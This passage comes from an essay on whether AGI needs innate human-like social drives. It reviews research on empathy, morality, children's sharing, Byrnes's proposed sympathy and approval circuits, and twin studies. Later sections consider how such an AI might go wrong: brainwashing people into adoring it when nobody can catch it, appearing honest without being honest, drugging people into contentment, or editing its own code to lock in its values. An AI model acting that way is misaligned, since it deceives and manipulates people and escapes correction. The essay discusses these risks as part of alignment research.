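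Heyes accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy between people. But she argues that no one has shown that genes build the matching mechanism itself, because twin studies use measures that don't separate it from understanding emotions and responding to them. Her own evidence is also incomplete. Some brain areas become active both when a person does or feels something and when that person watches someone else do or feel it. Experiments have shown that learning shapes this overlap in areas that control movement, but nobody had tested whether it does so in the areas most closely involved in feeling, such as the anterior insula.

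A person can also catch someone's feeling without caring about them. Someone who finds a baby's crying painful can comfort the baby or leave the room, and Heyes's account of the automatic part of empathy doesn't predict which. Robotics researchers have built the mechanism she describes. A human caregiver imitates a robot's facial expressions, and the robot learns to associate the caregiver's expressions with its own internal states. Afterwards it responds to laughter, smiles and frowns with matching expressions and internal states. This shows that simple association is enough for matching, but not that the robot cares about the caregiver. The engineers also had to supply the robot's internal states.

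If Heyes is right, empathy is also easy to lose. She warns that living among callous people could undermine it at any age. Byrnes similarly argued that sympathy that arises by accident in a machine will fade unless something rewards it.

### Morality without a moral faculty

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, extends the argument from empathy to morality as a whole. He counts a trait as innate only if people acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to that trait. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to play toy pianos, but nobody thinks they have an instinct for it. Fleas in a flea circus toss a ball to one another, but that game isn't innate either. They toss the ball because the trainer has coated it with a chemical they instinctively avoid. Prinz thinks morality is like both tricks, a product of general learning and of emotions that evolved for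 other purposes.

He also sets a high standard for what counts as moral. To hold a moral rule, a person must be disposed to feel guilt or shame at breaking it and to blame others who break it. A mature moral attitude extends to victims who are strangers. Bees that die defending the hive behave admirably, but they have no morality in this sense.

Prinz finds many exceptions to a ban on harming the innocent, which seems the most likely moral rule for all cultures to share. If morality were innate, we might expect some rules to be universal. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village. In parts of highland New Guinea, homicide accounted for 20 to 35 percent of recorded male deaths. People have also thought it acceptable to hurt others for punishment, for beauty and for fun, and a universal rule that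 allowed all of this would forbid little except pointless harm. Even the taboo on incest within the immediate family appeared in only 44 percent of the cultures in one large sample. Prinz suggests that most people avoid such incest anyway and don't need a rule against it.

Standards of fairness vary as well. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Westerners offer 45 percent on average. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, who farm small family plots and depend little on people outside the family, the average offer was 26 percent and the most common was 15 percent.

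Some philosophers compare morality to language, and argue that children know more about it than anyone has taught them. Between the ages of two and three, children already treat hitting someone as worse than breaking a convention, such as a rule about what to wear. Prinz replies that children get plenty of moral instruction. Parents tend to be forceful about hitting and to reason with a child about conventions. Other children may laugh at a child who wears pyjamas to school, but they get angry at one who starts fights.

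Prinz's account of how people learn morality begins with punishment. When a child misbehaves, parents threaten the child or withdraw their affection. The child comes to feel bad about the misdeed, and this feeling grows into guilt. The ability to imagine being someone else lets people feel anger on a stranger's behalf, and they can also feel guilty about their own feelings or lack of them. Every society needs to stop clever people from exploiting one another, so every society uses these capacities to build a morality. Prinz treats psychopathy as a case where the capacities are missing. Psychopaths are unusually hard to condition through fear and show little sadness, so he thinks the usual training can't work on them.

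This is a good argument against an innate moral code but a much weaker one against view one, because Prinz takes for granted most of what view one says is innate. He says that people are innately gregarious, suggests that they may be biologically prone to care about one another, and is willing to grant that sympathy is innate. A parent's withdrawal of affection can only teach a child who wants affection. Rosas (2012), in *Morality and the pro-social emotions*, accepts Prinz's distinction between kindly dispositions and moral judgement but doubts that it counts against nativism. For the design of a machine, whether it needs innate sympathy matters far more than whether that sympathy deserves to be called moral.

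### How children's sharing comes to differ

Prinz compares mostly adults, but experiments with children can show when cultural differences appear. In *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, House, Silk and colleagues (2013) tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults in six societies, including Los Angeles, the Shuar of Ecuador and a Fijian island. *Comparing children's sharing tendencies across diverse human societies* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that the children shared to a similar extent in all six societies until about age seven.

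In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) then tested whether social norms could explain this divergence. In eight societies, 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults chose between keeping two rewards and giving one of them to an absent, anonymous peer. Before choosing, each participant watched a short video of a local adult talking about the options. All the adult participants heard that both choices were fine. In six of the societies, some children heard that sharing was right and keeping both was wrong, while others heard that keeping both was right and sharing was wrong.

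About 54 percent of the American adults shared, compared with 20 percent of the Shuar and 20 percent of the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania. Adults were more likely to share if they thought the generous message was the more correct one. They were also more likely to share if others in their society thought so, whatever their own opinion, though this result is less certain because it comes from only seven societies. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults after about age eight, and the resemblance was statistically reliable from about age ten.

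The videos had a large effect. The generous message increased children's sharing (coefficient 1.47, 95 percent interval 1.07 to 1.86), and the selfish message reduced it (coefficient about -1). If these coefficients are log-odds, as is usual in models of a choice between two options, the generous message multiplied the odds of sharing by about four and the selfish one cut them by just under two thirds. The response to the messages developed in much the same way in all six societies. Children may partly have been obeying the adult on the screen, but norms spread in large part through a willingness to do what adults call right.

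Other kinds of fairness seem to depend less on culture. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015), 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 took part in a task where they could accept or reject unequal divisions of a resource. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies objected to getting less than their partner. Children objected to getting more in only three of the societies, and only at a later age. Nearly all children seem to learn or develop a dislike of being worse off, but their willingness to give up an unfair advantage seems to depend heavily on where they grow up.

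Some cross-cultural evidence also supports Prinz's requirement of concern for third parties. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) covers 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The children began to punish selfishness towards others in middle childhood, and this developed similarly in each society.

These experiments are strong evidence that children learn how much to share from the people around them, but weaker evidence about why children are willing to share or help at all. *Children consider others' need and reputation in costly sharing decisions* notes that children reliably help others by 18 months, years before they share at a cost to themselves, so the behaviour that varies most between cultures builds on a tendency to help that appears much earlier. House and colleagues attribute the pattern they found in 2019 to a universal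 human psychology for responding to norms. A machine could learn the norms in the videos without becoming inclined to follow them.

### The point of disagreement

One objection to view two is that it depends on innate rewards as much as view one does. A friend's smile can start a friendship only in someone who already finds smiles rewarding. Defenders of view two accept this. Turner agreed when a reader summarised his position as a general learning algorithm plus some evolutionary nudges towards things like friendship and food, many of which humans share with other mammals. He replies that the nudges can be simple because they develop into values mostly through learning.

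The two sides disagree about how complex the innate rewards have to be, rather than how many are needed. Consider a learner with human learning abilities and an ordinary human upbringing, whose innate rewards respond only to things genes can locate in advance, such as sights, sounds, touch and the state of its own body. On view two, this learner will usually come to care about other people enough to help them even when this leaves it worse off and it expects nothing in return. On view one, it won't unless some innate reward also responds to what it believes other people are feeling, or what it believes they think of it.

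View two is therefore compatible with a long list of simple triggers, but a single reward that depended on another person's feelings would be enough to show that view one is right. Any account of such a reward has to solve Turner's original problem. Byrnes believes the cortex learns from scratch, so he has to explain how a circuit in the brainstem or hypothalamus could respond to a thought about someone else's feelings when genes can't specify where in the cortex that thought will be.

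## View three: build in human social drives, then raise the machine among people

People who hold this view would give a machine human social drives and raise it among people. They agree with Yudkowsky that loving parents could not make a paperclip maximiser good, and with Turner and Pope that children learn most of what they value.

### Reasoning from human psychology

Jilk, Herd, Read and colleagues (2017) proposed a plan of this sort in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, for AGI that imitates the essential computations of human thought. The fourth author is Randall O'Reilly, who Byrnes thinks probably agrees with him about learning from scratch. AI safety researchers often warn against anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting a machine to get bored or jealous because a person would. Jilk and colleagues think reasoning from human psychology is legitimate, and even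 necessary, when the machine works the way a brain does. If its motives come from a copy of human machinery, what psychologists know about people is evidence about the machine.

*Bounded Alignment* (2025) goes further and argues that expectations about the safety of AGI in general should draw much more on animals and humans, since they have the only general intelligence that exists. This is harder to defend for a system whose design owes little to biology, and *Bounded Alignment* itself describes large language models that way.

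Jilk and colleagues also suggest that a brain-like machine may need social drives to become intelligent. In their account, basic drives such as hunger come before concepts and language, and shape what a mind learns. A baby that enjoys company, for instance, gets years of practice at talking and at guessing what people will do. Their view conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If they are right, engineers who left out the social drives might end up with a machine that isn't intelligent enough to be dangerous.

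Byrnes is less hopeful. In *Two subsystems*, another chapter of his online series, he separates drives that a mind plausibly needs in order to become intelligent, such as curiosity, from drives it could do without, such as the one that makes people kind to their friends. Con artists support this distinction, because they take an interest in people without caring about them. So even if intelligence requires a drive to seek out company, a machine might become intelligent without the kindness that would make it safe to be around.

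Jilk and colleagues would also copy the way human wants subside once satisfied. Someone who has eaten enough stops looking for food, whereas a paperclip maximiser would keep making paperclips indefinitely. Limits like this should make extreme behaviour less likely, although an agent with modest wants might still take extreme measures to stop anyone taking what it had.

*A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* proposes giving the robot a body and brain-like chips as well, and introducing prosocial goals in stages as it develops. Its supporting data come from simulations, which are very different from a robot growing up with people.

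### The missing piece

Byrnes condenses the plan into a formula, which he admits is somewhat oversimplified:

$$\text{suitable social instincts} + \text{suitable life experience} = \text{AGI with prosocial goals and values}$$

Byrnes doesn't want an exact copy of the human instincts. Engineers would presumably leave out rage, the lust for power and whatever makes teenagers rebel. But they can't edit instincts that nobody has described, and how those instincts work had stumped Byrnes since he took up neuroscience in 2019.

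He illustrates the difficulty in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, also part of the series. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. Byrnes thinks the remark hurts because people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired. He points out that children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it does nothing for them. He would also be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career.

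This is Turner's problem again, since Byrnes learned everything he knows about Rita, politics and veiled insults during his own life. A learning algorithm alone couldn't connect the thought to the innate drive either, because it would need a signal for when the connection was correct. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem.

### How a circuit could detect another person's feelings

Byrnes proposed an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and published a revised version in May 2026. His answer builds on a simpler case, the fear of spiders. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to small skittering things by triggering a jolt of arousal. People also get nervous when told there is a spider behind them, but no detector in the brainstem can respond to those words.

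Byrnes attributes this to what he calls short-term predictors, small learning circuits that he places mostly in the striatum and amygdala. A predictor receives activity from the cortex as input, and the brainstem supplies the correct answer, in this case whether the jolt of arousal is happening. The predictor gradually learns which cortical patterns go with the jolt. Its output returns to the brainstem along a fixed line and can trigger the reaction by itself. The genes therefore have to specify only where the predictor is and what it predicts, not which neurons will represent spiders.

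This would solve Turner's problem for anything the brainstem can detect at least sometimes. But nobody has a sense organ for other people's feelings, so the brainstem can't supply the correct answer about someone else's dismay. Byrnes thinks the brain gets around this by using a predictor that learned from the person's own dismay.

For example, Anna is enjoying her lunch when her friend Ben walks in. He has just failed his driving test, and it shows on his face.

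Ben's face and voice set off detectors in Anna's brainstem. These turn her eyes and attention towards him and switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). There is good evidence for the detectors, since nearly all animals have innate ways of behaving towards their own kind, such as mating, parenting and herding. The flag is a hypothesis. Byrnes guesses that it is somewhere in the hypothalamus, and suggests looking for it by finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing its outputs.

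The flag also draws Anna's attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. Normally, the part of her cortex that represents feelings has to match the signals from her body, which currently reflect a pleasant lunch. Without that constraint, it represents whatever feeling best fits the rest of her thoughts. Those thoughts are about Ben, so it represents dismay.

Neuroscientists have evidence that the brainstem can redirect attention, but this momentary neglect of the body is conjecture, and Byrnes has no firm view on which brain chemicals might produce it. He warns that people are very bad at noticing brief gaps in their own attention. Failing to notice such a gap therefore doesn't refute the idea, but introspection can't support it either.

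Anna has a predictor that learned from her own displeasure. The pattern in her cortex now resembles the patterns that used to accompany that displeasure, so the predictor signals displeasure. Her brainstem receives this signal while the flag is on, and the combination means that someone else seems unhappy.

Byrnes's circuit avoids the fading of sympathy that he predicted in his reply to Millidge, because it controls when the predictor learns. In the simplest sort of predictor, each experience changes the connection strengths $w$ by the rule

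$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,x,$$

where $x$ is the activity in the cortex, $\hat{y}$ is the displeasure that the predictor expected, $y$ is the displeasure that Anna's body actually registered and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ stayed above zero while she looked at Ben, each meeting of this kind would teach the predictor that his dismay has nothing to do with her own state, and she would slowly stop responding to it. Byrnes proposes that $\eta$ is zero except when she is attending to her own body. What the predictor learned from her own bad days would then survive any number of meetings with unhappy friends.

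The whole theory depends on this step, and it is one of the least tested. Byrnes lists several ways the brain might turn the learning off and says he doesn't know which is right.

It remains to turn the signal about Ben into a motive. Byrnes adds a setting for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and a multiplier for how much seems to be at stake. He draws this as a circuit, but a rough formula for the reward would be

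$$r = a \times f \times p.$$

Here $p$ is positive if Ben seems pleased and negative if he seems displeased, $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $a$ is Anna's momentary arousal at seeing him. Ben is a friend and he is miserable, so $r$ is negative and Anna feels bad. If she hated him, $f$ would be negative too, and she would feel good about his misery. If he were her boss, $a$ would be larger and she would react more strongly to his mood, whether or not she liked him more.

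This is the most speculative part. Byrnes leaves open most of what makes someone a friend, though he guesses that people who bring good things gradually come to count as friends. The University of Southern California reports an experiment that fits this guess, in which its psychologists linked another person's happiness to rewards for the participants. The participants came to care slightly more about that person, and the effect lasted after the rewards ended. Heyes's theory of learned empathy would predict much the same result, so the experiment doesn't favour an innate circuit.

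Byrnes also cites a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues in which rats released trapped rats, but only those they were friendly with. He concedes that rats might do this without any such circuit, for example because they find a happy rat's squeaks rewarding.

He says he is less confident about the later parts of this account. He considers the detectors and predictors "rock-solid", feels fairly good about the role of attention, and thinks the circuit for compassion is oversimplified at best. However, his confidence doesn't always reflect how strong the evidence is. He is just as sure that the cortex learns from scratch, which other neuroscientists dispute.

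If the circuit exists, Anna has an innate reward that depends on what she believes Ben is feeling, which is the kind of reward that view one says people need. Turner could fairly reply that the circuit consists of crude detectors and ordinary learning, connected at places the genes can specify.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about the person receiving the reward at the time.

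| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward gives Anna a reason to cheer Ben up. She doesn't have to see him for it to work, because the predictors respond to thoughts as well as sights. Hearing about his failure over the phone would have upset her too. Byrnes thinks sympathy also motivates much of what people call moral reasoning. For example, the principle that no sentient being should suffer appeals to people largely because they find the thought of suffering unpleasant.

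But Anna could also stop feeling bad by looking at her phone instead of at Ben. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever pay attention to suffering than why they turn away from it. He thinks part of the answer is that they like to see themselves as compassionate, which he attributes to Approval Reward.

According to Byrnes, Approval Reward needs no extra mechanism. Suppose Anna says something kind, and Ben looks up and meets her eyes. Eye contact strongly triggers her detectors, so her circuit is most sensitive to his feelings when he is thinking about her. If he looks grateful, his pleasure rewards her. After many such moments, she comes to want people to be pleased with her in particular. Since thoughts can bring rewards too, she also enjoys imagining what someone she admires would think of her conduct, even if that person will never hear of it. Byrnes attributes pride, norm-following,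 status-seeking and the desire for credit for good deeds to Approval Reward.

Byrnes's evidence is mostly everyday experience. His nine-year-old son craves his parents' admiration but hardly cared about admiration from a four-year-old who idolised him, which fits the idea that approval matters more when more is at stake. The theory also makes a prediction that psychologists could test. People who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, should respond to eye contact but barely notice a stranger across the room, so their desire for admiration should be stronger relative to their compassion than it is in other people. Byrnes hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

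Byrnes acknowledges that the brain could just as well use several circuits, though the idea that one might explain so much is attractive. Readers have also found cases that fit the theory badly. One pointed out that a soldier can feel compassion for a wounded enemy and still want to win the war, whereas a simple switch between friend and enemy would make him enjoy seeing the enemy hurt. Byrnes could say that the switch flips when the soldier sees the wound, but he would then need to explain what flips it, and he has left most of that explanation for later.

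Another reader noted that people disapprove of harmless breaches of custom, such as wearing unfashionable clothes. Approval can sustain such a norm once people enforce it, but something else must have started it. Byrnes answered that norms can begin for reasons unrelated to approval, and that approval then keeps them going.

### What could go wrong with copied drives

Byrnes would give an AGI versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two drives that concern enemies. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers what might follow and is much less confident than his formula suggests.

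Byrnes wants Approval Reward mainly to hold sympathy in check, since an agent with sympathy alone would drug everyone into bliss, so the balance between the two matters. He reasons that an overwhelming sympathy drive would override every other motive and a negligible one would do nothing, so some strength in between should do some good without taking over. This shows only that intermediate strengths exist. Any of them might still be bad, and nobody knows how to find a good one.

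Even a well-balanced AI might slowly bring about the same outcome. It could respect social norms at every step while its influence shifted those norms, until people saw nothing wrong with a life of drugged contentment. Byrnes hopes that an AI that took pride in respecting people would notice this pattern in its conduct and object to it. He concludes that the danger is real but not inevitable.

Copied drives might also apply to the wrong things. An AI could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People make both kinds of mistake, and not always by accident. Another person's suffering is unpleasant, which gives people a motive to see the sufferer as an enemy or less than human, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine. An AI with Sympathy Reward would have the same motive.

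Engineers could use ordinary machine learning to build the detectors for human faces and voices. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people, not animals, and rely on people's concern for animals to protect the animals. Factory farms are a reason to doubt that this would be enough. The detectors also wouldn't permanently fix what the AI cares about, since someone who has always thought of bees as little machines can start caring about them after reading a blog post.

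A more basic difficulty is that Anna's circuit works because she has felt dismay herself, and an AI without a human body may have no comparable feelings for a predictor to learn from. Byrnes leans towards finding the AI's concepts of human emotions with interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what the parts of a trained network represent, and connecting those concepts directly to the reward function. The brain's solution to the symbol grounding problem would then be of limited help, and engineers would have to find the concepts that Turner said were hard to find.

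### Good conduct without the risk of getting caught

Byrnes worries most about whether an AI would still behave well once it had nothing to fear from anyone. He presents the question as a debate between an imaginary pessimist and optimist.

The pessimist thinks that the desire for approval restrains people because they have roughly equal power and can catch and shame one another. Byrnes habitually imagines being found out, but that habit would not restrain an AI that nobody could catch. Such an AI could also force people to approve of it. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. The pessimist adds that people tend to start behaving strangely or badly when they have no company, or when they hold unchecked power over others.

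The optimist replies that Byrnes has misunderstood his own honesty. Byrnes dreads being exposed as a liar even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public, although he knows that some of them will think less of him. Someone who feared only disapproval would mind the public disagreement more than being caught in the lie. Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and he is afraid of failing at that. People also sometimes want the good opinion of fictional characters, whom no one could brainwash.

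The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. If humans need regular contact with people who can hold them to account, engineers might be able to find the cause of that need and adjust it in a machine. The pessimist doubts this and suspects that a mind that never checked its idea of approval against real people could not keep that idea accurate.

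Byrnes ultimately thinks such pride can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if the engineers get the setup right. The optimist better explains why people are honest today, but that doesn't make human examples a good guide to a superintelligent AI, since the optimist concedes that even Lee never had absolute power.

Much would depend on what the AI took pride in. Byrnes describes two ways pride can develop, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might admire people who love wine and want them to admire him. Or he might love the taste, then come to admire others who share his enthusiasm and end up proud to be one of them.

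Byrnes prefers to start an AI with something like a dislike of confusion and an enjoyment of understanding things. Such an AI might come to admire clear and truthful people and take pride in being like them, which is how Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty. An AI that began instead by wanting a particular programmer's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest is enough to get the approval. Byrnes admits that he may like his idea partly because it is familiar, and he calls it a crazy and convoluted way to make a machine honest, one that nobody would have thought of without the human example.

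### Raising the machine

Jilk and colleagues want the machine to grow up with plenty of varied and positive human contact. Byrnes agrees that a loving family would probably work as an upbringing, provided the machine had the right drives, but he doubts that it is practical. Silicon chips switch roughly ten million times faster than neurons operate. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running calculations in parallel, the machine could think a thousand times faster than a person:

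$$\frac{10^7}{10^4} = 10^3, \qquad \frac{20\ \text{years}}{10^3} \approx 1\ \text{week}.$$

Twenty years of experience would then take about a week. If the upbringing also called for, say, 5,000 hours of conversation with people, that alone would take 30 weeks without a break, and the engineers might have to repeat it whenever a training run went wrong. Byrnes stresses that the true speed could be much lower, or even higher. But at anything like this speed, developers who insisted on raising the machine in a family would fall behind those who had convinced themselves they could skip that step. Ten copies of the machine could reduce the delay by talking to ten people at once and pooling what they learned.

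Byrnes suggests the machine could do most of its social learning by watching people. He thinks educated Westerners overrate deliberate teaching, and cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that adults in most cultures do little of it and use it mainly to manage children's behaviour. Engineers could show the machine sped-up videos and label the characters they wanted it to admire, which would give them more control than parents have over whom a child looks up to.

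One reader objected that babies learn much better from people who respond to them than from watching, and suggested a simulated family that runs at the machine's speed. Some engineers hope to use language models as surrogate parents for a similar purpose.

Byrnes's own theory is another reason for doubt. In it, the wish for approval comes from moments when someone looks at the learner and is pleased or displeased, but a character in a video never reacts to the viewer. The children in House and colleagues' 2019 experiments shared more after watching a short video of an adult, but they already had years of experience with people who reacted to them.

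The machine would also keep learning after its childhood. Byrnes compares this to children who move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better than the ones their parents taught. (Twin and adoption studies can address how long the effects of a human upbringing last.) An upbringing could still matter a great deal if the AGI took irreversible actions early on, or altered its own code to preserve the values it grew up with. Seth Herd, one of the 2017 authors, had already considered whether brain-like motives would remain stable. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Herd*, describes his project on the safety of AI motivated in the same basic way as people.

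### A co-author's change of mind

A co-author of the 2017 paper has since written, in an online discussion, that its approach is no longer adequate even for a fairly human-like AGI. Such an AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. The co-author describes Byrnes's attempt to reverse-engineer them as extensive and lonely.

The other reason would apply even if Byrnes succeeded. People with normal social instincts behave well within a particular kind of society, and an AGI would not live in that kind of society. The co-author points to slavery and genocide. Psychopaths may help start these atrocities, but the atrocities also require the cooperation of ordinary people, many of whom come to believe that the victims started the conflict or aren't really human. These beliefs let them keep thinking of themselves as good while avoiding a dangerous conflict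 with their peers. Others know these beliefs are false but go along to protect their families.

In Byrnes's terms, Approval Reward is working normally in many of these people and helps switch off their sympathy. A faithful copy of human drives would include this weakness. Another participant in the discussion replied that a language model has no peer group to put pressure on it. But a machine with Approval Reward would care what others thought of it, and if developers ran thousands of copies, many of those others would be machines like itself.

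## Twin and adoption studies of empathy and callousness

All three views make claims about how upbringing affects a child, and those claims are hard to test in ordinary families because the parents who raise a child usually also supplied its genes. Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, studied 550 twins with an average age of 14. Parents with more of the callous traits of psychopathy tended to be harsher and less warm, and to have more callous children. We can't tell from the resemblance alone whether the children learned callousness from that treatment, inherited it, or both.

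Twin and adoption studies separate the effects of genes from those of the home. Both show why people differ in moral concern, but not why people have it at all.

### How a twin study divides variation

Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and share essentially all their genes. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people, as ordinary siblings do. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, the extra resemblance presumably comes from the extra genes they share.

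Researchers express the resemblance as a correlation. It is 1 if twins always score equally far above or below the average, and 0 if one twin's score doesn't help predict the other's. $r_{MZ}$ is the correlation for identical (monozygotic) twins, and $r_{DZ}$ is the correlation for fraternal (dizygotic) twins. The standard model divides the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. $A$, the heritability, is the share associated with genetic differences. $C$ is the share due to the shared environment, meaning influences other than genes that make children raised in the same home more alike. $E$ is the share due to the non-shared environment, which is everything else that makes siblings differ, including chance and measurement error.

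Identical twins have all of $A$ and $C$ in common, while fraternal twins have half of $A$ and all of $C$:

$$r_{MZ} = A + C, \qquad r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves half of $A$, and the rest follows:

$$A = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad C = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}, \qquad E = 1 - r_{MZ}.$$

Suppose that scores on an empathy questionnaire correlate at 0.50 in identical twins and 0.28 in fraternal twins. Then

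$$A = 2(0.50 - 0.28) = 0.44, \qquad C = 0.56 - 0.50 = 0.06, \qquad E = 1 - 0.50 = 0.50.$$

So 44 percent of the differences in empathy scores go with genes, 6 percent with the shared home and 50 percent with everything else.

These results are sensitive to small errors. If the fraternal correlation had been 0.32, $A$ would have been 0.36 and $C$ 0.14, more than twice its original value. A small sample could easily produce a change of that size by chance. Researchers now usually fit a statistical model to all the twins at once, which gives margins of error, but the reasoning is the same.

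$C$ also covers less than people usually mean by upbringing. If a divorce makes one twin more considerate and the other more withdrawn, the effect counts towards $E$, even though its cause lies within the family. The method assumes that identical twins don't get more similar treatment than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait, and critics dispute this.

### How an adoption study separates genes from home

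A child adopted soon after birth gets its genes from one set of parents and its home from another. If the child grows up to resemble its biological parents, genes are the most likely reason, although conditions in the womb could also contribute. If the child resembles its adoptive parents, the home is the most likely reason, unless the adoption agency chose the family for its similarity to the biological one.

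Researchers can also compare siblings when the biological parents raised one and an adoptive family raised the other. Full siblings are equally related wherever they live, so a consistent difference between the adopted siblings and those who stayed suggests that their different homes caused it.

This comparison can show a large effect of upbringing even when $C$ is small. $C$ depends on how much the homes in a sample differ and how much those differences matter. If nearly all the homes are good enough, $C$ may be close to zero. The sibling comparison shows what happens when a child moves from a troubled family to one that officials have vetted, a much bigger change than moving between two typical families.

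### Empathy

Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020), in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, pooled the results of earlier twin studies. The heritability of affective empathy, which they call emotional empathy, was 48.3 percent (interval 41.3 to 50.6) across 13 studies. The heritability of cognitive empathy was 26.9 percent (18.1 to 35.8) across 15 studies. The intervals don't overlap, so genes seem to account for more of the variation in how much people share others' feelings than in how well they understand them.

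In performance tests of cognitive empathy, the shared home accounted for 11.9 percent of the differences between people, though the interval was wide, from 2.6 to 21.0 percent. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues describe one such effect in *Shared environment effects on children's emotion recognition*, which tested 344 seven-year-old twins on recognising emotions from faces and voices. Children could plausibly pick up this skill at home from parents who talk about feelings or show them openly.

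Heritability estimates depend heavily on the type of test, however. Researchers gave 742 twins and other siblings a questionnaire on cognitive and affective empathy, and a test in which people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Heritability was 27 percent for cognitive empathy on the questionnaire, almost exactly the pooled figure. For affective empathy and the eyes test it was between 52 and 57 percent, and most of the environmental influence was non-shared. The eyes test seems to measure cognitive empathy, yet its heritability was about twice that of the cognitive questionnaire.

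Part of the reason may be that the researchers corrected the eyes test for unreliability, which removes measurement error from $E$ and raises the other shares. If a test has a reliability of 0.65, for example, an uncorrected heritability of 35 percent becomes $0.35/0.65$, or about 54 percent. The questionnaires also measure what people believe about themselves, and someone who is bad at reading others may not know it.

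There are separate figures for sharing a feeling and understanding it, which partly addresses Heyes's complaint that twin studies don't separate the automatic matching of feelings from understanding and responding to them. But asking whether someone feels sorry for people in trouble still doesn't distinguish catching a feeling from caring about the person. A heritability of about half is also consistent with her theory that babies learn to match feelings. If nearly all babies get hundreds of chances a day to learn, differences between caregivers may hardly matter, and the remaining differences could come from how readily each baby learns.

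Researchers can observe small children instead of relying on questionnaires. In *The developmental origins of a disposition toward empathy* (2008), Knafo and colleagues observed 409 pairs of twins at several ages between 14 and 36 months. The child's mother and an examiner each pretended to be in pain. The researchers noted how concerned the child seemed, whether they tried to work out what was wrong, and whether they tried to help.

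Empathy and helping increased with age, and children who showed more empathy than others at one age tended to do so later. Genes had a growing influence on the differences between children as they got older, while the shared environment had less. Some genetic effects may appear only as the brain matures, and older toddlers also have more say in what they do and whom they respond to. The home still had some lasting influence, because the shared environment helped explain why children's empathy relative to others stayed similar from one age to the next.

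The more empathic children also helped more, and this link was mainly environmental rather than the result of the same genes making children both concerned and helpful. This fits the idea, part of view two, that children have to learn what to do about another person's distress. But the environmental part could also include passing causes, such as tiredness that keeps a child from noticing distress or helping.

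A self-report questionnaire study of 606 pairs of Italian twins aged 18 to 65 suggested that upbringing might affect empathy differently in men and women. In women, genes accounted for about half of the differences in total score and the shared environment for none. In men, genes accounted for about 5 percent and the shared environment for 40 percent. The contrast was sharper for affective empathy, where genes accounted for about half of the differences in women and none in men, and the shared environment for none in women and about half in men.

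The sample was too small to establish this. It had 117 pairs of identical brothers and only 53 pairs of fraternal brothers. The shares for men's total scores imply correlations of about 0.45 and 0.425, so the standard error of the heritability, by the simple formula, is roughly

$$2\sqrt{\frac{(1-0.45^2)^2}{117} + \frac{(1-0.425^2)^2}{53}} \approx 0.27.$$

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the data for men are compatible with anything from no genetic influence to a heritability above 50 percent. The full model also used brother-sister pairs, which add some precision. The difference between the sexes was not statistically significant. Hatemi and colleagues had earlier found almost the reverse in young Australian adults. Genes accounted for a large share of the differences among men, while the differences among women came almost entirely from non-shared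 environment or error.

The Italian researchers' explanation is useful even if their result turns out to be a fluke. Italian families have long pressed girls to look after relatives but expected less of boys. If nearly every family trains its daughters to be caring, that training can't explain why some women are more caring than others. But it will show up as a shared-environment effect in men if only some families train their sons.

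### Callousness

Heritability estimates are generally higher for callous-unemotional traits. In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of British twins at the end of their first year of school. To study the most callous children, they selected the 459 same-sex pairs in which at least one twin scored 1.3 or more standard deviations above average. These pairs included 612 highly callous children.

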